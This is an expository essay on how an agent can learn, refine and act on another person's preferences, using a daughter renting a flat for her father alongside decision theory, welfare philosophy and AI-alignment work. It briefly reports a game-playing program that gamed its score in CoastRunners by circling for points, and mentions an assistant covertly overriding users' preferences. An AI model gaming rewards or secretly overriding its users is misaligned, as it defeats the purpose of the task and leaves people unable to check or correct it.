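# How to act on another person's preferences: learning them, choosing under uncertainty, and combining them across people

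## The task and the ideas it needs

People often have to make choices for one another. Parents choose schools, doctors choose treatments for unconscious patients, trustees invest other people's savings, and computer programs now book, buy and answer messages for their users. In many of these cases the aim is to do what the other person would prefer, but the chooser only partly knows what that is. Several disciplines have studied how to do this well, mostly with little contact with each other.

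An ordinary case shows most of the difficulties. Viktor is 78, recently widowed, and in hospital for a routine operation. He has sold his house and asked his daughter Ana to find him somewhere to rent. One option is a third-floor flat with no lift on Mill Street, the street where he has lived for forty years. The other is a ground-floor flat across town, next to a clinic. If he can't get either, he will move into Ana's spare room.

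Ana first has to decide which of Viktor's preferences to go by. He wants Mill Street partly because he thinks his old friends still live there, but two of them have moved away. She could follow the wish he has, or the one he would have if he knew (his idealised preference). His answers also contradict each other. He put the third-floor flat first when she described the view and last when she described the stairs. Where he has said nothing, she has to infer what he wants from what he does. He walks to the same café every morning, but that could be for the coffee, the exercise or out of habit. She can phone the ward and ask him, though he is tired and the landlord wants an answer by six. Once he is out of hospital, they could look at flats together, and Viktor could watch what she picks out and correct her, instead of Ana deciding alone.

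If Ana holds out for Mill Street, she may lose both flats, and she does not know how much of that risk her father would accept. If he had a stroke during the operation, she might no longer be able to ask him. Moving also changes what people want, so after a year beside the clinic Viktor may be glad to live there, partly because Ana moved him there. His sister, who dislikes Mill Street, may decide to share the flat. A housing association choosing for ten thousand tenants would have to learn their preferences from ratings and survey answers instead of from knowing them for a lifetime.

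### Principal, agent and preference

The principal is the person on whose behalf the agent makes a choice. The agent may be a relative, an adviser, an official or a machine. Here Viktor is the principal and Ana is the agent. Decision theorists call anyone who deliberates and acts an agent, so they would also call Viktor an agent if he chose his own flat. Lawyers use the word more narrowly. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of American law from the American Law Institute, requires that both sides agree to the arrangement and that the agent act subject to the principal's control. The agent's authority ends when the principal dies or, unless a written instrument provides otherwise, permanently loses capacity. The broader sense used here also covers a daughter who decides for a father who can no longer control her decisions.

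A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Preferences are comparative and belong to somebody, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses these two features to distinguish them from judgements that a thing is simply good, or better in some impersonal sense. Viktor likes Mill Street better for the company and the other flat better for the lack of stairs. Philosophers call these partial preferences. His all-things-considered preference is the ranking he reaches after weighing them together. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that economists mean the same thing by the word. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), disputes this and doubts that economics needs an explicit definition at all.

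In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to anything mental. On that definition Viktor prefers whatever he picks, so he can never choose against his own preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. One reason to accept their view is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which prize they win in a lottery. An agent has a more practical reason, because it needs to be able to conclude that a particular choice was a mistake. On this view, it can treat choices as evidence about preferences, and sometimes as poor evidence.

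### From preferences to numbers

Rankings alone are awkward to use when outcomes are uncertain, so decision theorists work with numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome in such a way that the person prefers one uncertain option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

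EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. Living on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and each is 50% likely. Staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than 100, so the person should choose the boat.

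Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to obtain numbers like 200, 20 and 100 from preferences over gambles. If Viktor ranks the Mill Street flat first, the ground-floor flat second and the spare room last, we can give the spare room a utility of 0 and the Mill Street flat a utility of 1. Any two numbers would do, as long as the better outcome gets the higher one.

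To place the ground-floor flat on the scale, we can offer Viktor a choice between having it for certain and taking a gamble that gives him Mill Street with probability *p* and the spare room otherwise. He takes the gamble if *p* is 0.95 and the certain flat if *p* is 0.2, so at some value in between, say 0.6, he is indifferent. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and since he is indifferent, the ground-floor flat must also have a utility of 0.6. If he instead needed a 90% chance of Mill Street before he would gamble, the flat would have a utility of 0.9, which means he would regard it as nearly as good as Mill Street.

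This procedure takes for granted that Viktor evaluates gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what that amounts to. A utility function of this kind exists for a person if, and only if, the person's preferences over gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A in the person's eyes, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
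- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B. This is what guarantees that Viktor has a *p*.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, then a 30% chance of B is at least as good as a 30% chance of A, provided the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage.

An agent who assigns utilities to a principal is therefore assuming that the principal's preferences meet these conditions, at least roughly, and all four have critics. Some people object to continuity because they say they would never risk their life for $10 at any odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which is such a gamble. Completeness and independence are harder to defend, and their problems come up again in the discussions of contradictory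 choices and risk.

### The arbitrary zero and unit

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so it carries no information about Viktor. It also does no harm, and a decision Ana faces shows why. She can sign for the ground-floor flat now or hold out for Mill Street. If she holds out and fails to get it, Viktor will have to live in the spare room. The table gives the utilities on four scales and the expected utility of holding out with a 70% and a 50% chance of success.

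| Scale | Spare room | Ground-floor flat (sign now) | Mill Street | Hold out at 70% | Hold out at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Doubled, plus 10 | 10 | 11.2 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Original, squared | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

On each of the first three scales, holding out beats signing at 70% and loses to it at 50%. The same is true of every scale Ana could make by multiplying the original numbers by a positive constant *a* and adding any constant *b*, so that *u′* = *au* + *b*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also shows that the utility function is unique apart from such changes.

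Squaring the utilities keeps the three outcomes in the right order but can change Ana's decision. On the squared scale she would hold out even at 50%, since 0.5 is more than 0.36, and Viktor would not want her to. Utilities therefore contain information that a ranking lacks, namely the ratios between differences. For Viktor, the step from the spare room to the ground-floor flat is one and a half times the step from there to Mill Street (0.6 against 0.4), and this ratio is the same on the first three scales. The ratios between the utilities themselves change from scale to scale, so it makes no sense to use these numbers to call one flat twice as good as another.

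Ana also can't directly compare her father's numbers with her aunt's. Two people can share a ranking, and even the figure of 0.6, when the outcomes range from misery to delight for one of them and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. Adding utilities across people requires a further rule for putting them on one scale.

A utility also doesn't measure how well off a person is. The gambles recorded only what Viktor would choose. Economists have encouraged confusion by using the word "utility" for both preference and wellbeing, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames this double use for serious mistakes. If utility did measure wellbeing, one unit of benefit for certain would always be exactly as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none. Broome thinks it quite plausible that the certain benefit is better.

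Broome quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 remark that one could just as well square the utility scale and say that the person maximises the expected value of the new scale's square root. In the table, that would mean keeping the last row and changing the rule for using it. Viktor would make the same choices, so his choices cannot show which row measures his wellbeing. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing that these utilities express the subjective importance people attach to their needs and interests. Broome replies that Harsanyi was misled by the word "utility", but grants that Harsanyi's own work contained a much better argument.

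### What he said, what he prefers, what is good for him

Suppose Viktor told Ana to take the cheapest flat on Mill Street. The cheapest is a basement whose landlord forbids dogs, and Viktor has a dog. If he knew everything Ana knows, he would pick the third-floor flat. The stairs hurt his knees, which he expects to get worse, but a neighbour on the landing is going blind, and he wants to go on reading to her in the evenings. The ground-floor flat by the clinic would be best for his own health and comfort. So Ana would sign for the basement if she carried out his instruction, the third-floor flat if she did what he prefers, and the ground-floor flat if she did what is good for him.

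Instructions are the easiest of these to check, and following them leaves the principal in control. They usually fail when taken too literally. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel also describes a program that had learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

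The law already guards against some of this. An agent must follow lawful instructions, but according to *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015), the agent must also interpret them as the agent reasonably understands the principal would want when the agent acts. Ana would be misinterpreting her father's instructions if she signed for the basement.

Acting for a person's good can protect them from their own mistakes, but it relies on the agent's view of what is good for people. In *On Behalf of Another*, a dissertation outline on the ethics of trusteeship, the philosopher Dana Howard distinguishes a benefactor, who acts for someone's good, from a trustee, who acts on their behalf. Howard argues that a trustee should be open to the possibility that some of the person's values conflict with their own wellbeing. Viktor's evenings with his neighbour are a mild example. Many ordinary preferences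 are like this, because people care about their families, justice and keeping promises as well as how their own lives go.

Defining wellbeing as whatever a person would want under ideal conditions narrows the gap. Howard replies that this definition shifts from what is good *for* the person to what is good *according to* the person, which seems right. The definition would imply, for example, that the stairs are good for Viktor.

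The task is to act on what the principal prefers, and that aim has critics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper, argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about those things but a poor final target. Howard argues that agent and principal are partners in a joint venture, and that even a perfectly informed preference cannot relieve the agent of responsibility for its actions. Both objections concern how much authority a preference should have, and it is still just as useful for Ana to know her father's preferences.

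### A loyal agent, and the fields that study the task

Ana may have wishes of her own. She might like her father's company in the spare room, or sleep better if he lived beside a clinic. The theory sets such wishes aside and assumes that the agent's only difficulty is ignorance. Principal-agent economics and fiduciary law study agents who may have competing interests. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), Ross gave agent and principal separate utility functions and asked what fee would motivate the agent to act well. In *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors* (2013), Sitkoff describes the fiduciary obligation as the law's main way of keeping agents loyal when they have discretion.

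The work on loyal agents comes from many fields. Decision theorists supplied utility functions and the conditions under which they can represent a person's preferences. Economists developed ways to infer preferences from purchases and other choices, and welfare economists used preferences to judge policies that affect many people. Social choice theorists studied voting and other rules for combining rankings. Philosophers asked which preferences deserve weight. Lawyers and medical ethicists considered who should decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves, and by what standard.

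Machine-learning researchers came to the subject later and treated inference as an engineering problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, a program observes behaviour and infers a reward function, the field's name for a utility function defined over states of the world and actions. The vocabulary is still unsettled. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers who try to align AI systems with people seldom explicitly address the difference between values and preferences, and often name desires or intentions as the goal instead.

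## Deciding which of a person's preferences count

Viktor still doesn't know that two of his friends have left Mill Street, so Ana has to decide whether to go by the wish he has now. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three kinds of preference that someone in Ana's position could try to satisfy. Actual preferences are the ones a person has when the choice comes up. Informed preferences are the ones the person can form from accurate information and careful judgement. Ideal preferences are the ones the person would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability.

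Viktor's actual preference is for Mill Street. Ana could find out his informed preference by telling him about his friends, having him climb three flights of stairs once he is well enough, and asking again. She can't test his ideal preference this way, since it is what he would prefer if he knew how every year in either flat would turn out.

### From mistaken wishes to an ideal advisor

Harsanyi's version of the distinction is the best known among economists. He separated manifest preferences, which people show in what they say and do even when they are mistaken, from true preferences. In 1982 he defined true preferences as those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Fumagalli classes that definition as ideal. Harsanyi later renamed them "informed preferences" in *Utilities,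 Preferences, and Substantive Goods* and required only that the person have the relevant information and make full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he doesn't know that only medicine A would cure it. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A.

Harsanyi suggests two ways to find out what someone's informed preferences are. The first is to work out which option best serves what the person already cares about, as with Ron, who wants to recover. The second is to look at what knowledgeable people prefer and presume that this person would agree, unless something prevents them from enjoying the benefit. The second method is riskier, because Viktor might still be bored by opera after ten seasons even if most people who know it well love it.

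Both methods also depend on what the agent believes. As Harsanyi concedes, Ana can only work out what Viktor would want if he shared her beliefs, so two agents with different information will attribute different informed preferences to him. A good way for Ana to check is to tell him about his friends. If he still wants Mill Street, she can no longer claim that knowing about them would change his mind.

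A further problem is that a person imagined with more knowledge may no longer want what the real person needs. crazy88 and a co-author, in a post on the forum LessWrong, give the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times. A fully informed version of this person would already know the times and have no wish to look them up. In a 1986 passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this by making the informed self an advisor. He imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons faultlessly about means and ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual situation. A+ would tell A to look up the film times. An informed Viktor who already knew which flat would suit him might likewise want the real Viktor to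 spend an afternoon in each.

### Whether anyone could know enough to advise

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the advisor has to know what each is like. Sobel holds that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one can bias their experience of another. For example, someone who has spent twenty years in a monastery can no longer find out what it is like never to have thought of entering one.

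The advisor might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life alongside all the others is very different from living it, so the final comparison could still be wrong. The process might also drive the advisor mad. Even if it worked, a person's outlook changes over the years, so Viktor would have a different advisor for each stage of his life, and these advisors might disagree. Sobel adds that an advisor used to perfection might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

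Connie Rosati made a related criticism in 1995 (reviewed in Norlin 1995). She argues that what is good for people must connect with what they care about, and an ideal advisor may care about other things. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how a tactless person's remarks hurt their friends. The tactless person may have none, and so may not be moved by what the advisor wants. Her second argument, which is close to Sobel's, is that an advisor able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from the inside would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own from which to prefer either.

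Norlin replies that Rosati shows only how hard such an advisor is to imagine, and that both arguments apply only to *full* information, not to a theory that asks what people would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument, finds a similar gap in it, because it assumes that the advisor must never be wrong. If rough comparisons are good enough, the advisor doesn't have to have lived every life. They are good enough for most of what an agent does. Ana is choosing between two flats, and Viktor can learn most of what matters about them without becoming someone else. The objections still apply to choices that would change who he is, where the available information may not be enough to settle the matter.

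The same outline quotes a puzzle from the philosopher David Enoch about why anyone should idealise a person's wants. We charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. So if a person's wants are what make things valuable for them, it is unclear why the wants need improving. Ana has an answer in Viktor's case, because he wants the flat for company and the facts about his friends help him find it. That answer covers mistakes about means, but it gives her much less reason to correct what he wants for its own sake.

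Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed idealisation as a goal for powerful machines in 2004. He called the goal humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, defined partly as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", where people's wishes converge. In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes the basic method. A machine builds a model that predicts how a person decides, replaces the person's false beliefs in the model with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, the machine works out that they want water. Yudkowsky grants that it is hard to get coherent advice from an accurate model of a muddled human being.

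crazy88 and the co-author point out that this is a method for discovering what people value, so it can tolerate errors that would sink a definition. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade. That gives disagreeing advisors a way to reach a decision, and none of them needs amnesia. They concede that it may not help against advisors who look down on ordinary lives.

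Fumagalli gives up ideal preferences as untenable and defends informed ones, which can tolerate some ignorance and inconsistency. Critics say that nobody can reconstruct informed preferences from people's muddled choices. Fumagalli replies that the muddle is seldom total. If someone's choices occasionally go round in a circle, the rest still show a good deal, and people often revise such choices when they notice the circle. If the amount someone will pay for a thing depends on how a question describes it, the answers still give a lowest and a highest figure. (Whether there is a consistent set of preferences underneath is a question for the discussion of contradictory choices.)

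Another objection is that satisfying a preference, however well informed, may not make the person better off. This is more of a problem for Fumagalli's theory of wellbeing than for Ana, who is trying to do what her father prefers. The bigger problem for her is that Fumagalli lets the amount of information required vary with the person and the choice, so an agent who dislikes the principal's answer can always say that the principal did not know enough.

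### Preferences an agent might leave out

Many people would hesitate to act on some preferences even if no amount of information would change them. Philosophers have proposed filters to exclude such preferences, but an agent can misuse any of these filters to exclude preferences it merely dislikes. Harsanyi, for example, refuses to count preferences that come from compulsion, such as a neurotic's constant hand-washing, and suggests that the more pointless a behaviour seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. He applies this to the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who spends his time counting blades of grass. Rawls had concluded that counting grass was this man's good. Both accounts start from the same facts, and Harsanyi's verdict depends on what seems pointless to him.

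**Antisocial preferences.** Harsanyi also wanted to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He was asking how much each person's satisfaction should count towards the good of everyone, and he thought a morality founded on goodwill could not require anyone to help with cruelty. If Viktor wanted the third-floor flat to keep an old enemy on the second floor awake, few people would expect Ana to help. But if he refuses to rent from a landlord who once cheated his wife, he is also acting from resentment, and Ana has no good reason to ignore that preference.

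Fumagalli notes that some philosophers reject the filter because what is good for a person and what is moral are separate questions. Ana can keep them separate by admitting that her father wants revenge but declining to take part. If she wants to exclude a preference as antisocial but can't name anyone it would harm, she is probably enforcing her own taste.

**Preferences about other people's lives.** The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a fair count of preferences should leave out external ones, meaning preferences about what other people get. Suppose nine households are deciding what to do with a shared yard. Four want a garden for themselves, and three want a playground for their children. The other two would use neither, but they support the playground because they are fond of the three families. The playground wins five to four if every preference counts, but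 loses four to three if external ones are left out. Dworkin objects that counting external preferences gives the families' wishes more weight because other people like them. Prejudice can likewise give people's wishes less weight because their neighbours dislike them.

The filter can also hurt the people it should protect. If only one household includes a wheelchair user, the neighbours' support for a ramp is external, so the filter leaves the ramp with one vote. An official can exploit the rule by dismissing outsiders' views on only one side of a dispute, but anyone can detect this by applying the rule to both sides. The filter makes little sense for a single principal. Viktor prefers Mill Street largely because he wants his neighbour to go on hearing her books. Harsanyi would likewise drop external preferences when combining preferences across people, but not necessarily from each person's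 own utility function.

**Preferences adapted to deprivation.** Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen worried that very poor people learn to want little, so a policy of satisfying preferences would give them little. He often cited a 1944 health survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows called their health poor or indifferent, although widows were notably deprived. As a remedy, Martha Nussbaum proposes that governments secure a list of capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, even for people who have learned to do without them.

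Information may not correct these preferences, because the fox could know everything about grapes and still not want them. Yet most people adapt to what they can have, often wisely. If Viktor took up chess when his knees became too bad for mountain walks, his love of chess is just as real. Elster allowed for this by distinguishing unconscious adaptation from a deliberate effort to change what one wants.

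An outsider who dislikes somebody's way of life can easily dismiss their contentment as adaptation. The best test is to offer the person the missing option freely, with time to try it. If they try it and go back to their old life, an agent that still discounts their preference is relying on its own view of a good life.

**Things the person will never learn of.** Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Long afterwards, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. The cure doesn't seem to make Parfit's own life go better. One response is to count only people's preferences about their own lives. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a different restriction, under which people benefit from a satisfied desire only if they are aware that it is satisfied.

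Harsanyi objects that we want real success and real love, and would not accept an illusion even if we could never tell the difference. If Viktor's friends only pretended to like him, he would have lost something he wanted. Harsanyi also doubts that the filter is needed, because he thinks sensible people give remote matters little weight. But wills and legacies suggest that many people care a good deal about what happens after they die.

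The restriction belongs to theories of wellbeing and is much less useful to an agent acting on someone's behalf. Suppose Viktor asks Ana to send money anonymously to a former colleague, and he will never find out whether she did. If she leaves out only the preferences whose neglect he can't detect, she is filtering his preferences for her own convenience.

**Desires the person wishes not to have.** Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt held that the addict identifies with the second desire, which suggests that an agent should favor that desire too. Harsanyi similarly says that an addict who seeks medical help after careful thought really prefers to quit. He rejects Richard Brandt's test, which counts a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the consequences. A craving could pass that test even if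 the addict had firmly decided to quit.

But higher-order desires can also be the mistaken ones. A gay man from a hostile community may wish that he were not attracted to men, and an agent who cared about him would hesitate to side with that wish. An agent also can't tell from the drug alone whether a person would want to take it. Harsanyi expects most dying patients to want their painkillers even at the risk of addiction, but Freud refused strong ones so that he could think clearly. An agent misuses this filter when it appeals to whichever level of desire supports its own view. For example, Ana would misuse it if she quoted Viktor's wish that he didn't smoke but ignored his wish that he didn't fuss about his health.

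Being sure that a person's preference is mistaken does not by itself entitle an agent to override it. Harsanyi would permit force only to prevent intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to bystanders, but he feels free to refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink.

### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors doubt that an AI system should take anyone's preferences as its final target, however carefully it filters them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* attributes four theses to what it calls the preferentist approach:

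1. People act, roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, and designers should build and judge AI systems by that standard.
3. A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can.
4. A system that serves several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

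The paper groups these views together and argues that most methods for aligning AI assume at least two of them. Its first argument against the third view is that people's preferences have gaps. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. Preferences also change with context, other people's opinions and time, and the paper finds no neutral way to decide which version a machine should serve.

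The paper also argues that the usual training methods aren't really aimed at preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. The raters usually respond to a narrow question, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. Their ratings show how good an answer is of its kind, but give little information about what they, or later users, want overall.

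The paper therefore proposes that a system should meet the standards of its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general assistant, the paper suggests the ideal of a *good assistant*, which stays unsure about what its user wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It puts the user's deeper values ahead of a passing request when they conflict, and it may refuse to harm others. The paper accepts that a learned reward function can work well for bounded tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost.

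Much of this is compatible with acting on preferences. The paper itself says that an assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers. Under the ideal, Ana should be honest about her uncertainty and not manipulate her father, but she still needs to know what he wants before she can pick a flat. Negotiated standards also raise the earlier questions again, because the negotiators will have preferences about the outcome, and some of those will be ill-informed, malicious or adapted to deprivation.

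Roles can also leave an agent plenty of room for its own values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that role-appropriate standards may sometimes override people's preferences to support their relationships and institutions. If an assistant can override a user's preferences without telling them, the user can't tell whether the standard it applied is good or just convenient.

Several publications from 2026 take up the criticism. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 highly cited papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the finding supports the criticism of earlier practice but can't show whether the criticism has changed anything. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that training on people's comparisons locks in their preferences as they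 were when the comparisons were collected. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, from momentary wishes to long-term commitments, and finds it unclear which layer should have authority, a question Frankfurt's addict also faces.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target but think negotiation could end up endorsing bad values. They want an AI system to meet a fixed minimum standard, which is to aim at competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. The system should adapt to people's differing values only beyond that standard. Their main evidence is that people say they want accurate and honest answers but reward answers that agree with them.

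That evidence counts against actual preferences, as they show up in ratings, and in favour of informed ones. Kazeev and Phan describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. The floor goes beyond informed preferences only where someone fully understands the situation and still wants, say, help with a bribe. Refusing then limits what the system will do for anyone, much as Ana might refuse to forge a signature on the lease but still choose the flat her father prefers.

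## Handling choices that contradict each other

Viktor ranked the third-floor flat first when Ana described the view and last when she described the stairs. He knew about both all along, so she can't resolve the contradiction by giving him more information. Experiments have produced similar reversals by changing details that few people would give as a reason to choose differently.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes two of these experiments. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value coffee mugs. Some chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Every student could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. One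 explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and the sellers were thinking about losing a mug.

In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon picked unhealthy snacks more often.

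Economists call these features of how a choice is presented "frames". Psychologists can explain why a frame changes what people choose, but the explanation doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Occasionally an outside measure shows which choices are mistakes. For example, some energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest, which is a mistake because they presumably want to pay less. Ana has no such measure for weighing a view against stairs.

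She could act only on the answers that Viktor never contradicts, or try to work out what he would choose if he made no errors. She could also give him more options instead of trying to satisfy his preferences.

### Acting only on what is never contradicted

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule. They describe each choice situation by the options on offer and by its ancillary conditions, which are features that may affect the choice but that the agent treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the order of a list or which option is the default. They then define an unambiguous choice relation:

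*x* is unambiguously chosen over *y* if the person never chooses *y* in any situation where *x* is available.

Suppose Ana asks Viktor about every combination of the two flats and her spare room, once after describing the view and once after describing the stairs.

| Options offered | His choice after hearing about the view | His choice after hearing about the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Third floor, ground floor | Third floor | Ground floor |
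| Third floor, spare room | Third floor | Spare room |
| Ground floor, spare room | Ground floor | Ground floor |
| All three | Third floor | Ground floor |

Viktor never takes the spare room when he could have the ground-floor flat, so he unambiguously chooses that flat over the spare room. His choices in the other two comparisons reverse when the frame changes. Ana therefore knows not to put him in the spare room if she can get the ground-floor flat, but she still doesn't know which flat to sign for.

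Asking more questions under more frames won't help, because one exception cancels a comparison and no new answer can restore it. If Viktor picked the spare room over the ground-floor flat after one bad night on the ward, Ana could no longer use the rule to rank the two. If someone would demand $7.12 to sell a mug but values it at $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money, the rule favours the mug over any sum below $3.12 and the money above $7.12, but gives no answer at $5.

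In return, the agent never overrules the person, because it treats whatever they pick from a set of options, under any frame, as an acceptable choice from that set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property settles more comparisons. They also prove that the rule can't rank options in a cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A, provided the agent knows what the person would choose from every possible set.

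An example in Thoma (2026), *The precision fallacy*, shows how choices can form a circle. A small flat has a medium commute and is close to nature. A medium-sized flat has a short commute but is far from nature, and a large one has a long commute and is a medium distance from nature. Someone who counts advantages will choose the medium flat over the small one, the large over the medium, and the small over the large. If this person takes the medium flat when all three are available, Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the medium flat above the small one and the small one above the large one. It does not rank the medium and large flats against each other, which breaks the circle.

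The rule depends on how the agent distinguishes a frame from a feature of the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour is a feature of the option. The time at which a person chooses doesn't pass this test, so it counts as a frame. Suppose someone chooses fruit a day ahead but cake on the spot. These choices alone can't determine which one the agent should trust. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others the later one because pleasures are easier to appreciate up close.

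An agent may also discard a choice that was plainly a mistake. According to Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Bernheim later proposed two conditions. The person must have misunderstood the options despite having the right information, and would have chosen differently had they understood them. Suppose Viktor picked the spare room over the third-floor flat only because he thought there were five flights of stairs, although the listing in his hand showed three. Ana could drop that answer, and the third-floor flat would then beat the spare room, but she still couldn't rank the two flats.

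### Working out what he would choose without error

Perhaps Viktor has a settled ranking and Ana's descriptions keep distorting it. Infante and colleagues call economists' attempts to remove such distortions preference purification. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008). Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This resembles an informed or ideal preference, but its main purpose here is to correct for the frame.

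Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker worked out a mathematical version in 2001. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a model to those answers in which people give extra weight to losses and distort probabilities, then removes both effects and uses what remains to choose the treatment.

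A simplified calculation for the mugs shows what this method assumes. Someone who values losing a mug at the median of $7.12 and gaining one at the median of $3.12 puts about 2.3 times as much weight on the loss. Removing the extra weight gives a corrected value of $3.12, but this assumes that the extra weight is an error. An economist who thought that people don't appreciate a mug until they own one would correct the lower figure upwards instead.

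Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Their example is Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. They imagine giving Joe Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact, and see no reason why the cake's position must then stop affecting him. These abilities and facts don't determine how much cake should matter to Joe compared with his waistline, and the display could still affect which of the two he thinks about.

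Hausman, who defends purification in some cases, replied that we can tell what Joe prefers without imagining an inner agent. In Hausman's version, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This suggests that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, so his underlying preference is for fruit.

The rejoinder *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives more of Joe's story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which self is the real one doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

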